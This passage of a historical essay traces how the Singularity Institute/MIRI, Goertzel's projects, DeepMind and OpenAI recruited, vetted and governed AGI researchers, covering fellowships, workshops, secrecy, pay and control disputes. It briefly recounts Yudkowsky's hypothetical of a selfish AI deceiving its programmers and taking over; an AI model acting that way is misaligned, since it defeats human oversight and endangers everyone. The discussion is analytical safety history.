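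They expected little from governments. They argued that if some countries banned AGI after a breakthrough had made its benefits obvious, others would probably press ahead, and that before such a breakthrough it would be too hard to say which programs to ban. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards human-level AI and reached no definite conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later favoured much tighter control, and suggested that governments might restrict advanced AI to a small set of approved researchers. Goertzel (2015) replied to this suggestion.

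### How fast each side expected progress to be

Goertzel's approach needs a period in which AIs are intelligent enough for us to learn something about their morality but too weak to do much harm. In 2010 he thought there would be such a period. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until an AI had very obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. Some of the nine proposals depend on this more than others. He and Pitt admitted that a community of AIs offers no protection if one member suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest.

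Starting early was supposed to lengthen this period. Developers would turn the same ideas into working systems more slowly in 2012 than in 2022 or 2032, when they would have better tools, so ethical theory would have more time to keep up. The argument is sensible as long as the early work improves people's understanding of safety more than it speeds up later development. An open project has particular trouble meeting that condition, because once better tools arrive, anyone can use its findings about making AIs powerful.

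Webmind's timetable did not allow for such a period. At the start of 2001 its engine was too slow to teach, and its managers had planned to reach human-level intelligence by mid-2002. Meeting that goal would have left them about eighteen months at most to raise the AI and learn from the experience. Goertzel's patience about theory fits his expectations in 2010 much better than it fits the plans of the company he ran ten years earlier.

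The Institute's argument is strongest if takeoff is fast, but it does not depend entirely on speed. In his example, Yudkowsky gave the selfish AI a year to take over the solar system because he knew Goertzel expected slower progress. The example requires only that the AI become able to deceive its programmers before they notice, and that nobody can stop it afterwards. Gradual progress would make both less likely, because a clumsier AI might try something similar first and get caught.

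The Institute would not build anything until it had a proof, so it could succeed only if the proof arrived before someone else's AGI. Its researchers therefore had to hope that AGI was a long way off but would then advance rapidly, and they had to recruit people who might finish the theory in time. Goertzel wanted to start early and progress gradually, so he could hire programmers straight away.

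## Recruiting and training mathematicians, 2009 to 2021

The Singularity Institute needed people who could finish a theory of Friendly AI, and its 2004 search had not found them. Yudkowsky recalled in 2011 that he had spent a few years trying to get other people involved before he realized he had to go back and explain the basics, because nobody could follow his advanced arguments without them. He did this in a long series of essays on rationality, many of them on Less Wrong, and said the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began writing them.

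An advertisement can recruit only people who already have the skills. Essays and training might produce more of them, but that takes years, and the Institute had to decide along the way who was worth training.

### The Visiting Fellows

In the summer of 2009, 15 Less Wrong readers gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, California, to work on the Institute's projects. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited more people to come at any time of year. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute, required applicants to be good at getting things done, serious about becoming more rational, and passionate about reducing existential risk. Her much longer list of optional strengths included dazzling brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, but also management experience, legal training, web design and an outgoing personality. She also wanted people who differed from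 the typical Less Wrong reader, because they might notice something the others had missed.

Applicants sent a short email saying why they were interested, what skills they had and what evidence they could give of them. The Institute paid for room and board, and for airfare if necessary, but offered no other stipend. Salamon did not ask for references or anything else that would test a stranger's honesty. This was probably reasonable, because a dishonest fellow would have found little worth stealing. The fellows worked on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", or on papers, websites and popular writing.

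A software developer from Sweden who was in the 2009 group described the experience in a reply to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the Less Wrong version of Salamon's post. After worrying about not being talented enough to contribute, the developer had spent five weeks of holiday at the house, helping with papers and with the website for the Institute's annual conference. The developer later returned to look for a programming job near San Francisco, partly to donate some of the pay. The programme could evidently turn readers into donors and collaborators, but it was much harder to produce someone who could solve the central problem.

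In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the Institute what the fellowship cost. Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, estimated about $15,000 a month. Murray and two research fellows received $1,500 a month plus room and board, and the others received only room and board. The Institute's four full-time employees earned between $36,000 a year (Salamon) and $80,000 (Yudkowsky), and it spent about $500,000 a year in total. At that monthly rate, the fellowship would have taken more than a third of the budget, although Murray said it had almost paid for itself by bringing in donations. The fellowship ended in March 2011, and the Institute planned a ten-week "Rationality Bootcamp" for that summer.

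Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival, but had little sense of whether the Institute had the right team to prevent one. He wanted to see the Institute do something that many people had tried and few had managed, such as a patent, a notable publication or a commercial invention. The staff replied that they had changed direction several times, and that publishing general insights about AI might be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested that they publish or sell something in a harmless area, such as speech recognition, which would also hold them accountable to something besides their own intuitions.

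He was right that a group that chooses its members by its own standards needs an outside check on those standards. But harmless areas are hard to identify. Speech recognition turned out to be one of the first big successes of deep learning, the method behind today's most powerful models.

### The olympiad standard

While Salamon recruited widely, Yudkowsky wanted a few exceptional people to work on the theory. When a Less Wrong reader suggested recruiting from Google, Intel, IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA, he replied that they were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad and of programming olympiads, other young stars, some older ones with experience, and as much variety of genius as he could fit into a very small group. "The professional skills I need don't exist," he wrote, so he looked for proof of relevant talent and the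 ability to learn quickly. He thought most people did not realize how impossible it was to advertise a job requiring such skills. A commenter on *Advice for AI makers*, another Less Wrong discussion, called Friendly AI a "multi-genius-decade sized problem" and recommended finding some fellow geniuses.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six hard problems. About half win medals. A medal gave Yudkowsky outside evidence about candidates who might be more able than he was. He had also seen what competition training could do when Marcello Herreshoff, who had such training and worked with him in the summers, took 30 seconds to prove a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour.

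But Yudkowsky also thought that about 95% of the difficulty in his own research would lie in working out which theorem was true and worth proving. Olympiad contestants are given the problem and know that a solution exists. One reader who replied, a doctoral student at the time, had met many brilliant people at the informatics olympiad and equally brilliant people at Google. This reader had found that skill at small problems does not necessarily carry over to research, which requires seeing analogies between theories and guessing which direction will be fruitful.

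By 2011 some of the Institute's supporters were impatient. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who discussed decision theory on Less Wrong, complained that years of Yudkowsky's blogging had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Carl Shulman of the Institute answered that growing numbers of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and that some had begun doctorates in AI. The Institute had lacked a core team for them to join, but Yudkowsky planned to return to research full-time after finishing a book on rationality. Shulman was fairly confident that, with abundant funding, he could assemble a competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure about a world-class team, and noted that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 people who had won or would win a Nobel Prize.

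Dai then asked how talented a team would have to be before its attempt did more good than harm. Shulman doubted that talent mattered most, since more talented people are more likely to achieve both good and bad outcomes. He put more weight on how well the members reasoned, what motivated them, the institution's culture and its willingness to develop theory before writing code. On motives, he mentioned personality and background checks, which Salamon's call had not required. Dai still worried that a careful team might prove a design safe and be wrong. He pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover a mistake in the proof, or an attack that their definition of security did not cover.

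### Muehlhauser's plan

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser turned these ideas into a recruiting plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He was not certain that the Institute should host such a team, but he thought the effort would be worthwhile because people fit to join it would be useful to almost any attempt to reduce the risk from AI. He listed six main traits they would need.

| Trait | Muehlhauser's reason |
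|---|---|
| Very high intelligence, especially in mathematics, probably at the level of an olympiad medallist | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics. |
| Trustworthiness | Most of the work would concern AI architectures, which could become more dangerous in the hands of less careful people. |
| Altruism | The fate of humanity might depend on the team. |
| Hard work and determination | The problem was very difficult and needed people willing to attempt what looked impossible. |
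| Deep commitment to reducing AI risk | A less committed member might leave for a hedge fund or Google, taking dangerous knowledge along. |
| Unusual rationality | The team had to avoid philosophical confusion, work effectively and hold together. |

Muehlhauser suspected that the number of people on Earth who met all these criteria was close to zero, so the Institute would have to create some. He called them "superhero mathematicians". Mathematical ability seemed to him the hardest of the six to teach, and he therefore put it first in a rough plan of five steps:

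1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Train them in rationality and the risks of AI.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and select the best few.

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute was looking mainly for young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers, and were better at inventing new mathematics. The Institute was helping to set up SPARC, a summer camp on rationality for secondary-school students who were exceptional at mathematics, at a cost of roughly $30,000. The camp would have no classes on risks to humanity's survival, but he expected it to interest students in doing good effectively. One of his best recruiting tools was *Harry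 Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long work of fan fiction in which Harry is a student of scientific reasoning. A surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments were reading it.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how severe the six requirements were. Suppose that 300 students win olympiad medals each year, that one medallist in five has each of the other five traits, and that having one trait says nothing about having another. The number who qualify each year is then

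300 × (1/5)<sup>5</sup> = 300 / 3,125 ≈ 0.1

or about one person every ten years. If training doubled the share who became committed to reducing AI risk, the result would still be only about 0.2 a year.

The answer changes a great deal if the traits tend to go together. If one medallist in five is committed, and each of the four other traits rules out only half of the remaining candidates, nearly four people a year would qualify. If the same fifth of medallists had all five traits, 60 would qualify. But nobody had measured how the traits were related, and they might also conflict, in which case even one person a decade could be too optimistic.

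Selection mistakes are also more serious when suitable people are rare. In the first example, a process that wrongly approved just 1% of the unsuitable medallists would let in about three of them a year, or about thirty for every person who really qualified. A three-month trial, like Pennachin's trial month at Webmind, is a better test of people's work than of their trustworthiness, because someone who hopes to exploit the team later has good reason to behave well until the trial ends.

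### Objections to the plan

Dai doubted that the six traits belonged together. He expected a highly rational person to be very uncertain about morality, and so not necessarily altruistic in the usual sense. Such a person might well consider AI risk the best cause to work on, but would be ready to drop it if the evidence changed. He took Yudkowsky's apparent certainty about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most overall well-being, as evidence against Yudkowsky's rationality. If the Institute had to choose, he thought it should take a more rational candidate over a more altruistic one.

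Another reader replied that moral uncertainty should still make people behave better than they usually do, since they can often help others a great deal while giving up little themselves. Dai was not convinced, partly because he thought he might share more values with a less altruistic candidate. The reply is fairly persuasive about altruism but does not address commitment. Muehlhauser's third step favours people who are unlikely to leave, who may also be the least likely to say the whole project is a mistake.

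Dai's other main objection was to the team's composition. As he understood the plan, one philosophically minded person like Yudkowsky would work with a group of mathematicians, and he asked who would catch the philosopher's errors. A mathematician can check whether a conclusion follows from a definition of Friendliness but may have no special skill at judging whether the definition is right. Dai would have preferred an even balance of philosophers and mathematicians, or recruits who each had both skills. He thought that failing to find a second person like Yudkowsky would be reason enough for the Institute not to build the team. He also wanted every member to strongly suspect that every idea has hidden flaws. Muehlhauser thanked him and said he was writing a follow-up that would take these points into account.

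Corwin raised the same worry about a lone architect in 2005. The objection is stronger here because the plan had a test for mathematicians but nothing comparable for philosophers.

Many readers objected to the olympiad standard. Some pointed out that winners have spent years training on artificial problems, often with private tutors or a parent who teaches mathematics. Others said that even talented students need years of further study before they can do good research. Muehlhauser answered that he had asked for ability at the level of a medallist, not for a medal, and invited suggestions for a better predictor. Someone proposed past research, but young people seldom have any, and when they do, their supervisor may deserve much of the credit for choosing a suitable problem and guiding them through it.

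Paul Christiano, a silver medallist who was a research associate at the Institute, defended contests on narrower grounds. He agreed that they miss most people of similar ability, but he thought they wrongly select far fewer people than almost any other measure available before a research career begins. SPARC's organizers had relied on them heavily for this reason. This is a good argument for using contests to find candidates, but it does not show that those candidates will become original researchers.

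The preference for youth was also open to doubt. One reader quoted a 1988 review that found mathematicians most productive in their late twenties or early thirties, although the average quality of their work did not fall with age. The reader then recalled once citing studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive. Muehlhauser said he would not turn older people away.

Readers also disagreed about how easily money could lure recruits away. A silver medallist in informatics had heard from many finance firms and start-ups, while a gold medallist in mathematics had heard from none in 20 years. A medallist from another science olympiad had two former teammates who were studying medicine "to make money". Muehlhauser wanted to address the problem by insisting on deep commitment, but one reader thought a former member working at Google might be useful, because he or she could warn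 the Institute about a dangerous project.

### From workshops to a team

The Institute soon found it more practical to judge people by doing research with them. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the meetings it held from 2012 to 2018. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and one other mathematician attended the first, a one-week meeting in November 2012. Twelve people attended the second, a three-week session in April 2013.

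Much of the early work concerned the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty for any AI that requires proof before it changes itself. Suppose the AI accepts a new version of its code only if it can prove that whatever the new version proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this about itself in general. So the AI could not approve a successor that reasoned by the same rules. The problem is a good test for recruits because it is precise enough for a mathematician to start working on within days, and nobody knows the answer in advance.

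In October 2013 Karnofsky asked whether this kind of work was attracting the right people. In the conversation, published by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser said he found it easier to interest the most intelligent people in technical problems than in strategy, and he hoped they would then think about strategy too. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who had attended the April workshop, thought this was too simple. He said that people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

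MIRI hired some of its staff from the workshops. In March 2014 it announced that it had hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed several new results. Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses before attending a workshop in December 2013. Muehlhauser told supporters to mark the date as the point at which "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team", and said that anyone else who wanted to join should apply to a workshop.

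Soares had been working at Google, which Yudkowsky had once considered not nearly good enough as a source of recruits. MIRI offered him a job soon after that week-long workshop, he recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*. He wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so, half of them as main author, and took over from Muehlhauser in 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski also appear in the list first as visitors and later as MIRI staff. This was a great improvement on 2011, when Dai had criticized the organization for failing to produce even one researcher.

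At a workshop, an organization can see how someone thinks, how quickly they learn and whether others can work with them, all of which are difficult to judge from an application. Candidates also get a fair chance to judge the organization. A workshop reveals little about whether a person can keep a secret, but this hardly mattered at the time, because MIRI was publishing descriptions of its open problems in the hope that outsiders would help solve them.

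### Engineers again

The workshops had begun to change by August 2016, when MIRI held its first on machine learning. MIRI announced in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that it wanted to grow quickly and was looking for exceptional software engineers. By the end of that year, it had hired the first members of an engineering team.

Soares explained the change in MIRI's *2018 Update*. He wrote that until then MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. It now had new ideas it could test by writing software, mostly in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. One aim was to find a different foundation for machine learning that people could understand from the start. Good engineers could help with this even if their taste in research differed somewhat from the existing staff's.

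He said recruits needed the ability of a high-end Google programmer, but not a doctorate, research experience, a background in machine learning, or "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". This was much lower than the olympiad standard, and lower still than the standard on the frightening requirements page of about 2003. Soares also told readers that salaries were more flexible than most people assumed.

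MIRI could now afford a proper recruiting operation. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reports eight all-expenses-paid workshops that year for computer scientists and programmers. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist, interviewed candidates and admitted only those he thought were probably above MIRI's technical standard for hiring. One participant joined full-time, four became interns, and about ten more seemed likely to join within a year. A separate summer programme, run with the Center for Applied Rationality, received more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 the year before.

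MIRI's nine research interns in 2018 stayed about two and a half months each. Together they cost roughly $170,000, or about $7,500 per intern per month. MIRI had found that higher pay attracted engineers it would otherwise have lost. The internships were nearly as long as the three-month trial Muehlhauser had proposed, and by early 2019 MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine and had made offers to two.

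The Institute added three researchers in 2018, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. By late 2019 it had gained eight in two years, against a target of about ten, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the team to 20. The recruiting succeeded, which is evidence that the shortage of suitable people had depended partly on how narrowly the Institute defined them.

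### What secrecy asks of vetting

MIRI also announced in its 2018 update that it would keep most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

Soares could not predict whether MIRI's ideas would also help people build more powerful AI. He hoped the ideas would resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors but makes nothing faster. But they might be more like probability theory, which cannot recognize a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case, publishing them might do harm. He also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and helped few outsiders.

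Another of his reasons was that some researchers, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not had time to consider. They found they could think more freely at closed retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. The new policy let them think about an idea and discuss it with colleagues without having to consider its dangers until they wanted to publish it.

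An organization with such a policy has to trust its staff more but has fewer ways to find out whom to trust. MIRI had watched Fallenstein contribute to its own research at four workshops before offering a job. After 2018 it had to judge most newcomers on other problems or let them see the secret work before it knew them well. Soares admitted that it would be harder to attract and evaluate researchers, and said MIRI would work hard to offset this.

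A reader of Muehlhauser's plan had suggested a partial solution in 2012. The Institute could give outsiders safe problems that resembled the dangerous ones, and invite the best performers to join the secret work. This tests ability quite well if the problems are similar, but it does not test discretion. MIRI needed people who would keep its secrets for as long as they mattered, even after a quarrel or after deciding that the project was wrong.

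In another comment from 2012, a reader proposed studying people who had held government security clearances and then moved to private jobs, to see whether they misused what they knew. That would at least have given some idea of how often such trust fails. A second commenter that year warned that people who are honest and altruistic in ordinary conditions may behave differently when they are about to gain enormous power, so their past conduct is poor evidence. Soares listed interviews, workshops and internships as ways into MIRI but mentioned no background checks.

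Candidates had to vet MIRI as well, and secrecy made this harder. Soares could only tell them that if MIRI's published theories did not excite them, the new work probably would not either. Even before the policy, outsiders had struggled to judge MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had found MIRI's impact hard to assess and relied mainly on detailed reviews of individual papers. It was MIRI's most important source of money and kept funding it after the policy began, giving $4.38 million in 2020.

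Secrecy also makes it more important that staff feel able to complain, because an organization that keeps its work private depends on its own members to report its mistakes, and frightened employees are unlikely to do so. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (the Center for Applied Rationality), a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 said they had written little in public about those years, largely out of fear. The researcher left before MIRI announced the policy, so the policy cannot fully explain that fear.

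### What became of the research

MIRI's own assessments of the new research grew gloomier. It described its progress in 2018 as "steady and significant", though considerably slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it still saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

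He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. If the execution was poor, MIRI may have hired the wrong people or managed them badly. If the theory was flawed, better engineers would only have failed sooner, and MIRI lacked the person Dai had asked about in 2012, someone able to catch the founders' mistakes. Outsiders could not help settle the question because MIRI had not shown them the work.

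Some of the staff tried to rescue the project and others turned to new experiments. Several left because MIRI was moving away from the kind of work that suited them. They had been through years of training, workshops and trials that tested whether they could do this research. They left knowing things that MIRI had thought too risky to publish. MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021 while it looked for another plan. It later called for a ban on building superintelligent AI.

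## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic choose their first staff, 2010 to 2023

While MIRI spent years looking for a handful of mathematicians, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had far more money and hired the people who went on to build today's leading AI models. DeepMind grew partly out of the Singularity Institute's circle. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* recounts that Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old Londoner, gave a talk on ways of building AGI at the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in August 2010. Hassabis founded DeepMind that year with Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee, and Mustafa Suleyman. Some of their first money came from Peter Thiel, an investor who was already one of the Institute's main donors.

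### DeepMind's mixed team

DeepMind's founders had different backgrounds. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on defining machine intelligence mathematically, and Suleyman had left Oxford to help set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims. Google DeepMind, as the laboratory has been called since 2023, says its early approach combined machine learning and neuroscience with engineering, mathematics, simulation and computing infrastructure. In a post about its progress, DeepMind (2019) wrote that breakthroughs come faster when disciplines meet, and that it still recruited people from games design and operations as well as research.

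DeepMind's founders recruited many of their early researchers through universities. Hassabis had known David Silver, who later led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, since they were students at Cambridge. Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra had studied at the same Swiss institute as Legg. Volodymyr Mnih came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and Koray Kavukcuoglu from Yann LeCun's in New York. These were two of the few places that then taught deep learning, in which a network of many simple connected units learns from examples. In 2013 these researchers showed that one program could learn to play several Atari video games using only the screen and the score.

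For DeepMind, a doctorate from the right research group was about the best available evidence that a candidate could do the work, although Yudkowsky had once called a doctorate in AI "negatively useful".

In 2011, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century. But the public record of DeepMind's early hiring contains much more about recruits' research than about their motives or views on safety. It also contains little about their pay, though by 2015 DeepMind had offered $250,000 a year to John Schulman, a young researcher who went to OpenAI instead.

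### A dinner and a round of offers

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, from reaching AGI first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages, which became public through Elon Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In May 2015 Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the fifty best people in the field. A month later he suggested starting with seven to ten people.

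Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe, did much of the recruiting. He knew little about deep learning, and recalls in *My path to OpenAI* that he asked two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, what to read. He also got back in touch with Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, college friends who had attended MIRI's workshops. That summer Altman invited Brockman, Musk, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and a few others to dinner in Menlo Park. They agreed that the organization should be a nonprofit and that it would need the best AI researchers in the world. They decided that assembling such a group from scratch was "not obviously impossible".

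Brockman volunteered that evening to work on it full-time. He later recalled that the team still lacked a technical visionary whose intuition the others could follow. They found one in Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had been at the dinner. As Hinton's student, Sutskever had helped create a famous image-recognition system.

On 11 December 2015, hours before OpenAI's public launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone on the team. He asked Musk whether he could raise all their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding researchers had each accepted $175,000. The day after the launch, OpenAI added $100,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

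This promise, which tested loyalty to the employer, is the closest thing to a test of character in the emails. Musk's recruiting advice was about talent. He told the team to look for people who had not finished a degree but were "obviously brilliant", and to recruit them before they made a breakthrough. When Brockman asked in February 2016 how far to go in matching rivals' pay, Musk answered that they would either get the best people in the world or be "whipped by Deepmind".

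The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show what the best people cost in 2016.

| Name | Background | Pay from OpenAI in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Image recognition and machine translation | $1,900,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Invented a method for generating realistic fake images | $808,243 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Professor of robotics at Berkeley | $425,000 |
| Vicki Cheung | Software engineering | $297,917 |
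| John Schulman | Learning by trial and error | $275,000 |
| Greg Brockman | Former chief technology officer of Stripe | $175,000 |
| Diederik Kingma | Methods for generating and training models | $172,917 |

Goodfellow and Abbeel joined partway through the year, and some of these sums include signing bonuses, as Metz (2018) noted in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. Sutskever's pay was nearly four times the Singularity Institute's entire annual spending around 2011. Yet he told Metz that he had turned down offers several times as large, and that others had done the same. Brockman's emails support this account, showing that Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year and that a Facebook engineer whom OpenAI was trying to hire was already earning $800,000.

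The mission did attract people willing to take less pay, much as low pay had once filtered for dedication at the Institute. But giving up a million dollars while still earning $275,000 is a different kind of sacrifice from living on a subsistence salary, and someone who does it may simply want to work with the best colleagues. Goodfellow returned to Google after eleven months.

Views on safety influenced who joined OpenAI, although there is no sign that it required recruits to hold any. Altman had told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In 2016, Brockman introduced eight recruits in *Team update*, including Christiano, who had already written extensively on AI safety. The entries for the other seven mention no interest in safety. One of them had three gold medals from the informatics olympiad, and another had golds in mathematics, physics and astronomy. Yudkowsky had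 wanted people like these to prove theorems, whereas OpenAI's medallists had already started working on machine learning.

### Why the work needed engineers

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both expected to design a mind. Their programmers would decide what its parts were and how they fitted together, which is why they cared so much about cognitive theory. In deep learning, researchers instead write a fairly short program that describes a network and a rule for adjusting the strength of its connections. They then show the network a great many examples, and the adjustments produce the ability. When Brockman asked him for a definition, Sutskever explained that this lets people build very sophisticated systems with "very few lines of code", since they write the model and the learning procedure but not the end result.

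That alone might have favoured a few gifted theorists. As late as February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large computer clusters were worth having but less important.

By June 2017 Sutskever had largely changed his mind, for reasons he gave in updates included in *OpenAI Email Archives*. A big cluster had once been useful mainly for running many small experiments at once, so a university could keep up with Google. Then several groups learned to use hundreds of processors for one experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger than anything a single machine could run in the same time. Sutskever now thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that past breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track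 of their ideas if they have to wait longer. Faster hardware therefore made bigger models practical, and he expected the right algorithms to follow. He asked for 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train these models, in place of 600.

Training one model on thousands of chips is an engineering problem because machines fail, data arrives late and a small bug can waste a week. Brockman wrote in 2019 that OpenAI had valued research and engineering equally from the start, and that a quarter of its team mainly used software skills. He had spent his first three years there as an engineer, only dreaming of becoming a machine learning expert. Ordinary technology companies teach software skills, so there were far more possible recruits than people who could work on the Löbian obstacle. In January 2018 Brockman hoped OpenAI would grow from about 100 staff at the end of that year to 900 at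 the end of 2020.

Andrej Karpathy, another founder, went further in an email that month. He suspected that computing power was necessary and possibly sufficient for AGI, since the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. That overstated the case, because Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, only seven months earlier. Sutskever was also badly wrong to expect robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. But both were right that progress over the next decade would depend heavily on computing power, while the Institute had prepared for the different problem of finding one brilliant design.

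Having hundreds of staff also changes what vetting can achieve. Wilson's lone architect could have hidden almost anything in the core of an AGI. In a large laboratory, no one person builds the whole system, but many people can access parts of it, and their employer can't know each of them as well as MIRI knew someone after four workshops.

### The ethics board at DeepMind

The founders of all three organizations thought they might need protection from the organizations themselves, or from whoever came to control them. DeepMind's founders asked for it when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and the terms barred military use of DeepMind's technology. Under a separate contract, the board was supposed to control any AGI that DeepMind created.

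The board was, on paper, a remarkable concession from a buyer paying hundreds of millions of dollars, but Google never published the board's membership or any decision it made. Musk attended an early meeting, held at SpaceX in August 2015, and was funding a competitor by the end of the year. The board may have restrained Google in secret, but the founders don't seem to have relied on it. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to isolate DeepMind from corporate interference. For several years he worked to spin it off, or at least to let it run independently.

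They did not succeed, and Google now decides who leads DeepMind. It merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu took over the unit in August 2026, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis became chief scientist of the parent company.

### Who would control OpenAI's AGI

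In June 2015, Altman first proposed that a foundation own the technology. Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that was not obvious. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule, the only safeguard in the early emails that would have applied directly to individual staff.

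Despite the openness implied by OpenAI's name, Sutskever told his co-founders in January 2016 that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He was answering the argument, from an essay about a hard takeoff, that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. Everyone should share the benefits of AI, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing the right strategy for the moment because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", and candidates who joined for the openness did not hear about the exchange.

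OpenAI's need for money made its founders confront the question of who would control it. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, but the 2016 to 2019 filings on ProPublica show about $131 million in donations. By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. In the negotiations over a new company, Musk asked for more than half of the shares and for initial control. He said his influence would quickly fall to about a quarter as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. He wanted every director to have "strong & sensible morals", but nobody in the emails proposed the same requirement for researchers.

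On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email called "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it would be foolish to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

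They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had kept quiet about control until then because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying at the nonprofit. In early 2018 he argued that only a link with Tesla gave OpenAI any hope of competing with Google, and he left the board that February.

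The emails are the best evidence that AGI builders worried about each other's character before they had much to fight over. They were also written during a negotiation in which everyone had a share to gain or lose. The two men raised the danger to the world a day after they had been considering a final commitment, and they said they had been willing to set the question aside until then. Nobody outside the group took part in the discussion, although everyone in it described it as a matter for humanity.

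Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's founding purpose. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### The charter and the nonprofit's control

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter stating that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". If a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Brockman had sketched the idea in January, when he told Musk that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". The promise was unusual for a laboratory, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify.

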